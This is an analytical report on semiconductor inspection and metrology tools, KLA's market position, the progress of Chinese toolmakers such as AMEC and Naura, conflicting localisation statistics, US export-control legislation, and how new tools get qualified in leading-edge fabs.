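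Engineers designing an inspection tool also need to predict how a defect will scatter light. *Modeling Study of Laser Beam Scattering by Defects on Semiconductor Wafers* (2017) explains that the standard formulas don't work for defects buried under the surface or in a stack of films. The researchers had to use a cluster of processors to solve the full equations for light, and they knew of no earlier published work that did this for the laser beam they studied. Toolmakers may have done similar calculations privately, in which case a newcomer would have to repeat them.

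### Resolution and speed

An electron beam can show details a few nanometres wide, but it is far too slow to inspect whole wafers. The scanning time depends on the wafer's area A, the width of a pixel p and the number of pixels the tool reads per second R:

time = A / (p² × R)

Halving the pixel width quadruples the scan time. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 7.1 × 10¹⁶ square nanometres, or 2.8 × 10¹⁵ pixels that are each 5 nm wide. The table gives the time for a full scan at illustrative speeds, excluding the time to load and move the wafer.

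| Tool | Pixel width | Pixels per second | Time for one wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One electron beam | 5 nm | 100 million | 327 days |
| 25 electron beams | 5 nm | 2.5 billion | 13 days |
| 100 electron beams | 5 nm | 10 billion | 3.3 days |
| Optical inspector | 50 nm | 10 billion | 47 minutes |

The speed of a single beam is roughly in line with that of older machines. The 2008 paper on arrayed e-beam microcolumns gives 10 to 80 hours for a whole wafer at 100 nm pixels. On the 8-inch wafers it describes, that works out to 11 million to 87 million pixels a second.

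A multi-beam tool scans with many electron beams side by side. It would need 10,000 beams to match the optical inspector's 47 minutes at 5 nm pixels. Such a tool is hard to build because electrons repel one another and every beam needs its own detector channel. But a fab doesn't have to inspect the whole wafer. With 100 beams, it could check 1% in the same time, which may be enough if engineers know where the design is most likely to fail. Multi-beam tools therefore let fabs use electron beams for more checks, but they don't replace optical inspection.

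Electron beams can also find faults that light can't. The beam leaves charge on the surface. A contact with a good connection to the silicon drains the charge away, while a contact with a buried break keeps it. The two then send different numbers of electrons to the detector, so the broken contact looks too bright or too dark in the image even if its surface is intact.

In *KLA at Cantor Fitzgerald Conference*, KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, calls optical and electron-beam inspection complementary. He recalls that KLA needed an electron-beam tool that was fast enough and could sort through the noise. Makers of power chips face a similar trade-off. According to *Coherent Fourier Scatterometry for detection of killer defects on silicon carbide samples* (2023), they need to check wafers throughout production without damaging them, which favours optical methods over high-resolution microscopes.

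### How metrology tools work

A metrology tool measures a structure that engineers already know is there. To measure overlay, it photographs a small target with marks in two layers and calculates how far one set has shifted from the other. To measure line width, the fab can use a specialised electron microscope called a CD-SEM (CD stands for critical dimension).

Chipmakers usually measure film thickness with an ellipsometer, which shines polarised light on the wafer and measures how reflection changes the polarisation. Its software then calculates which combination of thicknesses and materials would produce that signal. Optical critical-dimension (OCD) tools use the same approach to measure shapes, such as the profile of a transistor. If two different shapes produce nearly the same signal, a better model may help more than better hardware, so software can decide which supplier wins in this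 part of the market.

### How big is KLA's lead?

Castellano, who runs the research firm The Information Network, puts KLA's share of metrology and inspection at 73.8% in 2025, up from 72.6% in 2024. Applied Materials came second with 9.8%. Other sources give KLA a smaller share. AllMind's *KLA Q3 FY2026 slides* reports 58%, citing the company's own presentation, and *KLA Corporation (KLAC)* (Smiley, 2026), a report for an investment fund at the University of Iowa, gives about 60%.

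Most of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as the market. The market as Castellano defines it was worth $12.9 billion in 2025, so KLA's share was about $9.5 billion. If $9.5 billion were only 58% of the market, the total would be about $16.4 billion. KLA's figure presumably covers more kinds of tool.

It is also unclear how fast KLA's lead has grown. Castellano (2020), in *KLA Blows Away Competition in the Semiconductor Metrology/Inspection Market*, put KLA's share at 56% in 2019, which would mean a gain of almost 17 percentage points by 2024. But KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2025) reports a gain of nearly 2.5 points in process control over five years. KLA is unlikely to have understated its gain so much to its own shareholders, so Castellano's definition of the market has probably changed.

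In this market, KLA is strongest in optical inspection and film measurement. SemiAnalysis' *How Onto Innovation Is Gaining Market Share From KLA*, written before 2025, puts KLA's share of sales of certain film tools at over 90%. In 2025, KLA had nearly half the market for inspecting advanced packages, which join several chips together, according to Statementdog's *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of KLA's January 2026 earnings call.

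Other companies lead in several areas:

| Type of tool | Leading company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CD-SEM | Hitachi High-Tech | 66.3% in 2012 (Silicon Semiconductor) |
| Electron-beam defect review | Applied Materials | 50.6% in 2012 (Silicon Semiconductor) |
| OCD for gate-all-around transistors | Onto Innovation | Tool of record at TSMC, Samsung and Intel (SemiAnalysis) |
| OCD built into other tools | Nova | High share, no figure (SemiAnalysis) |
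| EUV mask inspection using EUV light | Lasertec | No share figure |

This market was already split into specialities in 2012, when KLA had 56.5% of wafer defect inspection.

The industry's move to EUV gave Lasertec, a Japanese company, a chance to compete with KLA. Some defects lie inside the mirror layers of an EUV mask and show up only under EUV light. KLA's experience with longer wavelengths helped less with these defects, and Lasertec was the first to release an inspection tool that uses EUV light.

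Applied Materials and ASML both compete with KLA in electron-beam tools. Applied said in 2022 that it had over half of electron-beam sales. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, replies that KLA still dominated inspection as a whole and that optical tools were gaining share. Both can be true, because electron-beam tools are only part of the market. ASML sold €825 million of metrology and inspection tools in 2025, about a tenth of what KLA sold.

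Applied Materials expected its process-control business to grow by more than 50% in 2026, helped by demand for electron-beam steps and new optical inspection products. On Castellano's figures, the business was worth about $1.3 billion in 2025, so 50% growth would add some $630 million. If KLA's process-control sales grew by 25%, they would rise by $2.4 billion. In that case, Applied's share would recover to about 11.5%, a little above its 2024 level of 11.1%, but not enough to threaten KLA's position.

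### What explains the lead?

KLA appears able to charge high prices. Smiley reports a gross margin of 60.9% in fiscal 2025, compared with 48.7% for both Applied Materials and Lam Research, and attributes the difference to a lack of price competition. That can't be the whole explanation, since ASML has no competitor in EUV and earned about 53% on new systems. Inspection tools may also rely more on software, which costs little to reproduce once written.

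#### Optics and light sources

There is good evidence that KLA does difficult optical work itself. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) lists custom optics among KLA's main advantages. IPqwery's *KLA Corporation*, a patent listing, includes a filing on crystals for deep ultraviolet light sources. These crystals have fewer flaws and contain less water, so they can withstand high power. KLA would have little reason to develop them if it could buy good enough ones.

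Optical parts also limit how quickly KLA can expand, since adding capacity to make them takes 12 to 24 months. An imitator would need equally good parts, and suppliers already short of capacity might not take its orders.

#### Algorithms

KLA has used AI in its inspectors since about 2018, starting with an electron-beam tool, and has redesigned its computers around graphics processors. Good software matters because up to 90% of detections are nuisances, harmless spots that take up the review tool's time. If an inspector flags 1,000 places and 900 are harmless, software that removed two-thirds of the nuisances without losing any real defects would cut the list to 400.

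But Onto, a smaller company, has beaten KLA with better software. In a gate-all-around transistor, the fab has to measure each silicon sheet through the layers above it. Onto took a spectral ellipsometer, a tool the industry had long used for flat films, and added software that models these three-dimensional shapes. SemiAnalysis reports that KLA's ellipsometers could not measure the sheets well because its modelling software was weaker. KLA therefore has to keep improving its algorithms to maintain its advantage, especially when chipmakers change the design of the transistor.

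#### Defect data

Smiley argues that a competitor could build an inspection tool but could not acquire 30 years of process data from TSMC, Samsung and Intel. This is the weakest of the proposed explanations. Smiley gives no evidence that KLA has pooled its customers' data or that doing so has improved its tools. Chipmakers guard what they know about defects, and TSMC is unlikely to want KLA to use its data to help Samsung. Much of the older data also comes from transistor designs that the leading fabs are now replacing.

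KLA's engineers learn from working in many fabs, even if they can't take the data with them. That experience is hard to measure, and other companies can hire the people who have it.

#### Work with fabs

In KLA's *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Wallace put more weight on the company's work with leading-edge customers and its 1,600 to 1,700 applications engineers. These engineers help each fab decide which defects matter and set up the tools to find them. KLA has more than 57,000 tools in use, or about 35 per engineer. A newcomer with ten tools at each of five fabs would probably need far more engineers per tool.

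Wallace has an interest in describing KLA's advantages as lasting, but Onto's success supports the point about early work with customers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel chose Onto's tool while they were developing their new transistors, then began to build their own analysis on top of its software. To replace it, they would have to test a new tool against everything they had built. SemiAnalysis considers this a sizeable barrier for any challenger, including KLA.

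#### A wide range of tools

Wallace also told analysts that process control is "a very high mix, low volume market", unlike lithography, where a company sells many similar machines. An imitator must develop many different tools and can spread the cost of each over only a few sales. KLA can reuse stages, computers and software across its range.

This protects KLA's overall position better than it protects any single product. Onto, Nova and Lasertec each focused on a few kinds of tools and did well. SemiAnalysis estimated that gate-all-around logic could bring Onto more than $400 million in revenue in 2025. That would be a lot for Onto but only about 3% of the market as Castellano measures it. Castellano also reports that every major competitor lost share that year. A challenger could repeat Onto's success several times and still be much smaller than KLA.

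#### Service income and research

KLA's *2025 Letter to Stockholders* reports $2.7 billion of service revenue in fiscal 2025, over three-quarters of it from recurring contracts. Quartr gives a median tool life of 24 years and reports that KLA earns more from servicing a tool over its life than from selling it. Service income holds up in downturns, when chipmakers stop buying new machines, so KLA can keep paying for research. But competitors can charge less for service, and Onto's cheaper service contracts were one reason its tools generally cost less.

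KLA spent about $1.35 billion on research in fiscal 2025 and about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The 2026 total combines the $1.13 billion KLA reported for the nine months to March with $399 million for the following quarter. It was about 11% of KLA's revenue that year, which I-Connect007 reports as $13.58 billion. Each year's research budget was larger than Applied's entire process-control sales in 2025, so Applied can't match it without losing money or drawing on its other businesses.

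The evidence for this financial advantage is strong, but the money comes largely from KLA's existing lead, so it helps explain why KLA stays ahead more than how it got there. A government could match the budget by spending $1.5 billion a year, but it would still have to find engineers and fabs to work with.

### China's inspection companies

Several Chinese companies make inspection and metrology tools, including Skyverse, which specialises in optical machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* puts the domestic share at about 25% in metrology (printed as "255", evidently a typo) and about 18% in lithography. It also reports that Chinese companies are close to parity or ahead in cleaning, etch, deposition and heat treatment.

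These figures may be too high. The same article gives an overall localisation rate of 35%, well above Yole Group's 23.2%. A lithography share of 18% also looks high for a country that began making immersion scanners only in 2026, so it may include many simple or older machines. The metrology figure could be inflated in the same way. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, and it puts metrology nearer to lithography than to etch.

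Chinese fabs still buy a lot from KLA. The company's sales in China were $4.01 billion in fiscal 2025, or 33% of its revenue, down from 43% a year earlier. Tighter export controls explain much of that fall, so it isn't good evidence that Chinese tools have caught up.

Fabs that can't buy from KLA have had to use local machines. On the July 2026 call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, suggested that China's memory makers already spend most of their process-control budgets with local suppliers. Wallace did not dispute this, but said KLA does well wherever it is allowed to compete. If both are right, Chinese inspection machines are good enough for some production, but fabs that can choose freely still prefer KLA's.

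### Is inspection more like lithography or etch?

An advanced optical inspector, like a DUV scanner, needs powerful ultraviolet light, excellent lenses and a stage that moves the wafer quickly and precisely. Both also depend on a few optical parts that a newcomer will struggle to buy. But an inspector doesn't have to print a pattern, and its position errors can be larger as long as the software can line up the images afterwards.

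For a company trying to enter the market, inspection is more like etch than lithography, because there are many separate types of tool and a newcomer can begin with one. Some weaknesses are also easier to work around. If a Chinese inspection tool is half as fast as KLA's, the fab can buy two or check half as many wafers, but a scanner with twice the overlay error would spoil the chips no matter how many the fab bought. The main difficulty at the leading edge is detecting the defects at all, and extra machines don't help with that.

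A new inspector is also safer to test than a new scanner or etcher, because it normally leaves the wafer unchanged. A fab can run the same wafer through a KLA machine and a local one, compare the two lists of defects, and settle disagreements with an electron microscope. Chinese fabs own many KLA machines, which have a median life of 24 years, so most should be around for a long time. Chinese toolmakers can measure their own progress against these machines.

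## What have AMEC, Naura and other Chinese toolmakers achieved?

Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese toolmakers went from almost nothing to about a tenth of the world market in both plasma etching and sputtering. They made far less progress in lithography and ALD. This difference is some of the best evidence on how easily newcomers can imitate each kind of tool, although the published figures conflict and the comparison isn't entirely fair.

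### AMEC and Naura

Engineers who had worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials founded AMEC in 2004, so it started with people who already knew how to build etchers. Its chairman, Yin Zhiyao, told China Daily that sales have grown by an average of more than 35% a year since 2012. Growth of 35% a year compounds to about a 67-fold increase over 14 years.

AMEC had more than 8,800 chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026. Three months later it had more than 9,300, according to *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on its third-quarter results. Applied Materials monitors about four times as many, but with 9,300 chambers, a one-in-a-thousand fault would still appear in about nine. AMEC has therefore largely overcome a newcomer's difficulty in learning about rare faults, at least for the steps where fabs already use its tools.

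AMEC says its etchers cover more than 95% of etch applications. It doesn't say how many of those applications fabs trust its tools with, which is a harder test. The company is also expanding beyond etch. It has over 20 new machines in development and says each now takes two years or less, according to 每日经济新闻's *中微公司：第三季度净利润同比增长159%* (2026), a Chinese summary of its results. In the first half of 2026, it bought control of a company that makes wafer polishing tools, which was quicker than developing its own.

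Naura, a state-backed company founded in 2001, has the broadest range of any Chinese toolmaker. It sells tools for etch, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning, ion implantation and resist processing. Its revenue was 6.05 billion yuan ($887 million) in 2020. In the first nine months of 2026 it was 31.5 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网's *北方华创涨停* (2026). Naura has delivered more than 1,000 sputtering tools and more than 1,000 vertical furnaces, according to 中财网's summary of brokers' research, *北方华创Q3利润环比增16.5% 平台化放量驱动估值切换* (2026).

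China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net in which Naura rose from eighth in the world in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. AMEC came 13th and the scanner maker SMEE 20th. Naura's place looks too high, because KLA is not ranked above it despite revenue of about $12 billion in fiscal 2025, while the highest forecast China Daily quotes for Naura was about $7.5 billion. Global Net may have left out inspection companies such as KLA. Naura's growth is impressive either way, but its sales ranking also reflects the many kinds of tool it sells and its customers' lack of alternatives.

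### Shares of the world market

CSET compared each country's share of world toolmaking revenue in 2019 and 2024, using data from the research firm TechInsights. TechInsights asks toolmakers for their revenue and fills gaps with public information and modelling. In the table, "about" marks 2019 shares calculated from the 2024 share and the reported gain.

| Type of tool | Chinese share, 2019 | Chinese share, 2024 | Leading country, 2024 |
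|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etch | About 2% | 11% | United States, 59% |
| All deposition | 2% | 7% | United States, 61% |
| PVD (mainly sputtering) | 1% | 10% | United States, 86% |
| CVD | About 1% | 7% | United States, 78% |
| ALD | | Under 1% | |
| Dry resist stripping | About 18% | 35% | China and Japan, 35% each |
| i-line lithography (365 nm) | | 4% | |

The dry etch figure matters most because that market was worth $18.5 billion in 2024, so 11% of it was about $2 billion. Naura and AMEC each had around 5%, so two Chinese companies succeeded at roughly the same time. All of China's gain in PVD came from Naura. In polishing, Hwatsing lifted the Chinese share from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023.

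The leading supplier in resist stripping, China's greatest apparent success, is Mattson Technology, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016. The market is only $300 million, and buying a company doesn't show how hard its machines are to copy. Naura is better evidence, since it entered the market only in 2024 and has a 7% share.

The data don't record where each tool was sold, so Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market can only be estimated. A rough estimate assumes that they sell only in China and that foreign etch companies make 42% of their sales there, as Lam did in fiscal 2024. Of every $100 of etchers sold worldwide, Chinese companies would then sell $11 worth in China and foreign companies about $37 worth, so the Chinese share of the home market would be 11 / (11 + 37), or about 23%. The same method, using the 41% of system sales that ASML made in China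 that year, gives only about 9% for i-line lithography, even though that is SMEE's strongest area.

### Why localisation rates disagree

The most widely quoted localisation rate comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that it rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. The 2025 rate was over 40% for both etch and deposition, 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography. Yole Group puts the overall 2025 rate at 23.2%.

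*Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) describes the 35% as a share of the tools installed in China's fabs. It isn't clear whether this means all the machines in use or only those bought or installed during the year. The second is much more likely, because the first is hard to believe. Suppose the fabs had 100 tools at the end of 2024, 25 of them Chinese, and added 20 during 2025. To reach 35%, they would need 42 Chinese tools out of 120, so 17 of the 20 new ones would have to be Chinese. If only half the new tools were Chinese, the total number of tools would have to grow by two-thirds in a year.

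Yole's lower figure may be a share of spending. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had about $19 billion of revenue in China in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and ASML's system sales there were roughly another $9 billion. The four largest Chinese companies in the same article (Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research) had combined revenue of about $8.5 billion, if Naura and Piotech kept up their pace of the first nine months. That is around 23% of these eight companies' combined total. Adding Tokyo Electron would lower the Chinese share and adding smaller Chinese companies would raise it, so the close match with Yole is partly luck. But the estimate suggests that 35% is too high as a share of spending.

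Whether a rate counts machines or money matters most in lithography, where prices vary so much. A fab with two simple Chinese lithography machines at €5 million each and eight ASML scanners at €43 million each would have 20% Chinese machines but would have spent less than 3% of the money on them. A rate of 18% and a rate under 5% could therefore describe the same fabs. The estimate of 9% for i-line also suggests that 18% can't be a share of spending on lithography as a whole.

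Even the trend in these figures is uncertain. TrendForce reports that since 2022 the rate rose by about 10 percentage points in metrology and 6 in lithography. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, reverses the two numbers. The order of the categories is more reliable, since etch and deposition are well ahead of lithography by both world revenue and the association's rates.

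### Falling margins

Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly, but their gross margins are falling. Naura's gross margin for the first nine months of the year fell from about 44% in 2024 to 41.4% in 2025 and 39.4% in 2026. AMEC's was 39.2% in 2025, down 1.9 points, and ACM Research's fell 5.7 points to 44.4%. Applied Materials' gross margin on semiconductor equipment is about 55%.

Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham & Co., blames price competition. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment*, he describes local companies undercutting each other for business that foreign suppliers used to have. The brokers in 中财网's summary instead attribute Naura's lower margin to research and the cost of introducing new products. Naura gives reasons that support both views, citing the cost of changing parts while customers test its new machines as well as discounts for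 bulk buyers.

If Shi is right, lower margins show that imitation has worked. Companies have to cut prices when a customer can get a similar machine elsewhere, and Chinese fabs now have more than one local supplier for some etch and deposition steps. But price cuts leave less money for the difficult tools these companies haven't yet mastered. Piotech's net income fell 27% in the first half of 2025 because of the cost of new products still in customer testing, even though its revenue nearly doubled over the first nine months of the year.

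AMEC's net profit more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026, to 4.13 billion yuan, but much of that came from investments. The company gained about 1.94 billion yuan on shareholdings that it values at market prices, and another 953 million from selling some of its stake in Piotech. Without one-off items, profit still rose strongly, by 83% to 1.62 billion yuan, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *中微公司：2026年第三季度净利润13.09亿元，同比增长159.02%*. AMEC also spent 3.2 billion yuan on research over the same period, or 31% of its revenue, about twice ASML's proportion.

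Naura's revenue grew by only 1.3% in the third quarter of 2026, although orders were still increasing. 每日经济新闻's *北方华创：第三季度净利润同比增长5%* (2026) reports that shortages of certain supplies were delaying deliveries. Naura didn't say which supplies were short or where they came from.

### What helped the toolmakers

State money helped. CSET traces much of the investment to the second phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"). The fund's third phase is expected to invest over $47 billion in the chip industry. TrendForce cites reports that the authorities are also preparing up to 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) in subsidies for chipmaking.

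Export controls also gave Chinese fabs a reason to spend their own money on Chinese tools. Before the controls, a fab that tried a local etcher risked its wafers to save money on a machine it could easily buy from Lam. Afterwards, it had to worry about losing Lam as a supplier, so Chinese fabs became more willing to develop tools with local companies, which gave those companies access to production wafers.

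More recently, the government has told chipmakers that at least half the equipment for any new capacity must be Chinese. The rule is unpublished, but three people described it to Reuters, whose account appears in GDN Online. They said chipmakers have to prove compliance through their purchasing tenders. The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push* adds that officials usually reject applications below 50% but make exceptions for supply shortages and for advanced lines where no Chinese tool is available.

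The rule reportedly took effect in 2025, so it can't explain the gains CSET measured up to 2024. But it makes later localisation rates weaker evidence of tool quality, because a fab may now buy a Chinese tool to get its permit even if it prefers a foreign one.

### Etch and lithography under one policy

Over the same five years, Chinese companies gained about nine percentage points of the world market in dry etch and almost none in lithography. The etch and lithography companies had the same government and largely the same potential customers. This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether etchers are easier to imitate than scanners, but the two groups differed in other ways.

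When AMEC started in 2004, its founders had already worked for the leading American toolmakers. The former ASML engineers known to have helped China came later, to work on its recent EUV prototype. SMEE might have done better if it had started with people who had similar experience in lithography.

The 50% rule also steers demand towards tools that Chinese companies can already make. If lithography takes a quarter of a fab's equipment budget, the fab can buy every scanner abroad and still comply by buying two-thirds of everything else at home. Before the rule, Chinese fabs could still get many of ASML's DUV scanners, which weakened their incentive to try a local one. China imported roughly $35 billion of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025. But AMEC grew even though Lam also kept selling in China, with $6.2 billion of revenue there in fiscal 2025.

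The government tried to create demand for Chinese lithography. TrendForce counts 421 orders from state-backed bodies in 2025 for domestic lithography tools and components, worth about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan, so most were probably for parts or small machines. At ASML's average price, the total would buy two or three DUV scanners. The figure excludes research grants and secret projects, and nobody has published the state's total spending on lithography, so it is unclear whether lithography received more money than etch.

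Revenue is also a poor measure of progress on a scanner. An etch company can start with an easy step, sell a few machines and use the income to work on a harder one, whereas an immersion scanner earns almost nothing until its optics, stages and software all work together. CSET's figures would have shown no progress on the immersion scanner that Aishengna began producing in 2026, even if its engineers were close to finishing it in 2024. The gap in technical ability is therefore smaller than the gap in sales, but the lack of early income is also one reason a scanner is harder to imitate.

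Comparing two types of deposition tool avoids many of these problems. Naura sells both PVD and ALD machines to Chinese fabs, with the same state backing. By 2024 it had 10% of the world PVD market, while all Chinese companies together had under 1% of the ALD market. On this measure, ALD looked as hard to break into as lithography. Customers may have wanted less ALD from Chinese suppliers, since it matters most for advanced chips, but that can't be the whole reason if those chips also need advanced etch.

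Since then, Naura has begun delivering one type of ALD tool in quantity, and AMEC says that more than ten of its deposition tools for advanced chips, including ALD, have entered the market. If sales of these tools grow as PVD sales did, that will suggest the share was low in 2024 mostly because Chinese toolmakers needed more time.

The gap between etch and lithography is good evidence that etchers are easier to imitate, because it is large and none of the other explanations seems to account for all of it. It doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much easier they are, and the ALD figures are a reason not to generalize from etchers to every process tool.

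### US export controls in December 2026

The United States has not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Congress is now close to updating them itself. Members of both houses introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of its sponsors, says it targets "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries "cannot build themselves" (*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). By that reasoning, the case for controlling a tool weakens as Chinese companies learn to make it.

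The original bill would ban sales and servicing of such tools throughout China, whoever the customer is. It would also give allies with large chip equipment industries, such as the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to match American controls. If they refused, the United States would itself restrict their companies' equipment. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

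On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress still has to pass the package. If it becomes law at the end of December, allies will have until about the end of May 2027 to respond.

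Negotiators have already softened the bill's servicing rules. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. The earlier version would have banned this, and analysts at Bernstein had warned that the original bill could make it nearly impossible to maintain tools in Chinese fabs.

Stricter controls would push more Chinese fabs towards AMEC and Naura, much as earlier controls did. But the US Senate bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, also covers components for chipmaking equipment. If the final law keeps that provision and it applies to parts that Chinese toolmakers import, Naura could gain customers while finding it harder to build machines for them.

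## How long does a new tool take to win a place in a leading-edge fab?

A new etch or deposition tool usually takes 18 to 24 months to get from installation in a leading-edge fab to approved production. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* calls this the industry standard but gives no source. AMEC's chairman Yin Zhiyao (also known as Gerald Yin) says even the largest toolmakers' new systems need two to three years of tuning.

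These delays mostly affect companies that imitate existing tools. An extra copy of an etcher that a fab already uses only has to match the others, while an imitator has to go through the whole qualification process and repeat much of it for each step it wants to supply.

### From demonstration to repeat orders

Fabs publish little about how they approve tools. *Change Qualification Framework in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper in an engineering journal, notes that little is known about how fabs approve changes of any kind. The order of the approval stages is fairly clear, but few have published durations.

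The toolmaker starts by processing demonstration wafers in its own laboratory. Digital Today reports that Applied Materials now makes test chips with the same dimensions as its customers' products, and prints them with an EUV scanner at a centre in New York State. Test chips also speed up measurement. To check how evenly a film coats a deep hole, engineers normally cut out a tiny sample and examine it in an electron microscope, and they can process about seven samples a day. A dedicated test chip gives a result in about three minutes.

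If the demonstration goes well, the toolmaker puts an evaluation tool in the customer's fab. ACM Research, which mainly makes cleaning tools, says it generally takes 6 to 24 months to get from first contact to a purchase order. Some customers pay for an evaluation tool only if they accept it, so ACM may wait 24 months or longer for its money. Of the roughly 1,120 tools it had delivered by the end of 2024, about 200 were still awaiting a customer's acceptance or decision to buy. A newcomer therefore needs enough money to build tools that customers may never buy.

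Engineers then match the tool to the existing process, adjusting its recipe until the finished feature has the shape that later steps require. Gottscho and Kanarik of Lam Research explained that, for the most difficult etches, getting a laboratory result to work on a full wafer can take more than a year. A toolmaker that has already done this work in its own laboratory has less to do in the fab.

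The tool then goes through reliability runs, processing wafers day and night while engineers watch for particles, breakdowns and drift. If n wafers in a row show no fault, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they need 30,000 clean wafers. A chamber that treats 15 wafers an hour would take 83 days. Four identical chambers would take three weeks, but the shorter test wouldn't show how a chamber behaves after three months of wear.

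The fab runs some wafers through the new tool and others through the old one for the electrical and yield tests, then puts them all through the rest of the normal process. Engineers compare the wires, transistors and share of working chips, and put some chips through an ageing test. If the results match, the fab runs small production lots, and if those also go well, the new tool becomes the tool of record. Repeat orders follow when the fab expands, and ACM tries to get these orders two to six months before delivery.

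### Why fabs avoid changing tools

A cheaper tool saves a fab very little compared with the value of the wafers it handles. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026), says Chinese tools can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones. If an established company's etcher costs $5 million and a newcomer charges 25% less, the fab saves $1.25 million, the price of 57 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers on Castellano's figures. A faulty tool running at 60 wafers an hour could ruin that many in under an hour. Newcomers have an easier time with older processes, where a wafer might be worth $3,000 and the same saving would cover more than 400 of them.

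Fabs have one good reason to approve a second tool for a step. Robinson estimates in *Setup Time, Tool Qualification, and Cycle Time* that it cuts the average time wafers spend at that step by about half, because they no longer depend on a single machine. But the second tool can be the same make as the first, so this helps a new supplier mainly when the established one can't deliver.

Chipmakers with several fabs have a further reason to avoid change. Barrett (2024) recalls in *Copy Exactly* that when he ran Intel's manufacturing, six plants nominally used the same technology but had different equipment and recipes, and moving a product between them was "next to impossible". In an early case, a reliability problem delayed a new Intel factory by three months, and its yields took about a year to catch up.

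Intel developed a policy called "Copy Exactly!" for its 0.5-micron chips. Engineers setting up a new fab copy everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in a pipe. They check that the new fab matches the original at four levels: the gases and power going into each chamber, the result of each step, the behaviour of test structures, and the finished chips. If something doesn't match, they must find the cause rather than adjust a setting to compensate.

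Under this policy, engineers can still suggest improvements, but Intel has to introduce each change at all its sites at nearly the same time. A new toolmaker therefore has to satisfy every site and be able to supply them all. Intel allows exceptions when the competitive benefit is overwhelming, but a 25% discount on an etcher probably wouldn't qualify.

The policy doesn't apply while Intel is still developing a process, so a newcomer has its best chance then. Other chipmakers behave similarly. ACM says its customers generally keep a qualified tool for the same step and chip generation as long as it performs to specification, although they may consider replacing it if it is limiting yield. TSMC began mass production at 3 nm in 2022 and scheduled 2 nm for 2025, so a toolmaker that just missed one generation could wait about three years for the next.

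### AMEC's route to 5 nm

TSMC approved a 5 nm etcher from AMEC about 14 years after the company's founding in 2004. AMEC had developed its first etcher in three years, according to a Chinese press report posted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a forum discussion. A leading Korean chipmaker later took less than a year to qualify one of AMEC's dielectric etchers for critical steps in 20 nm flash memory, then ordered the tool and began qualifying it for 15 nm, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AMEC expanding in Korea and developing 450mm etch tool*.

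In March 2018 AMEC announced the Primo Nanova, its first inductively coupled etcher for advanced chips. It designed the machine for critical steps at 5 nm and below, and already had one in production, according to *AMEC introduces ICP etch for memory* (2018). That December, AMEC announced that TSMC had verified its 5 nm etcher. *Chinese AMEC 5nm plasma etching tools* (2018) notes that AMEC was already supplying TSMC's 28 nm, 10 nm and 7 nm lines. TSMC did not begin volume production at 5 nm until 2020, so it verified the etcher while the process was still in development.

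Neither company has said publicly which steps the etcher performs. In April 2021 Yin said that an unnamed international customer was using AMEC's machines for "several key steps" at 5 nm and below, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese firm says its high-end etching equipment already used* (2021). That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that TSMC did not use them for the finest features, unless the "key" steps were less demanding ones. A 5 nm chip has many larger features, such as the upper layers of wiring, where the etch can be less precise.

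Even an easy step at 5 nm requires a clean and dependable machine, so TSMC's approval is good evidence that AMEC can build reliable hardware and support it in a leading fab. It doesn't show that AMEC could replace Lam throughout the fab.

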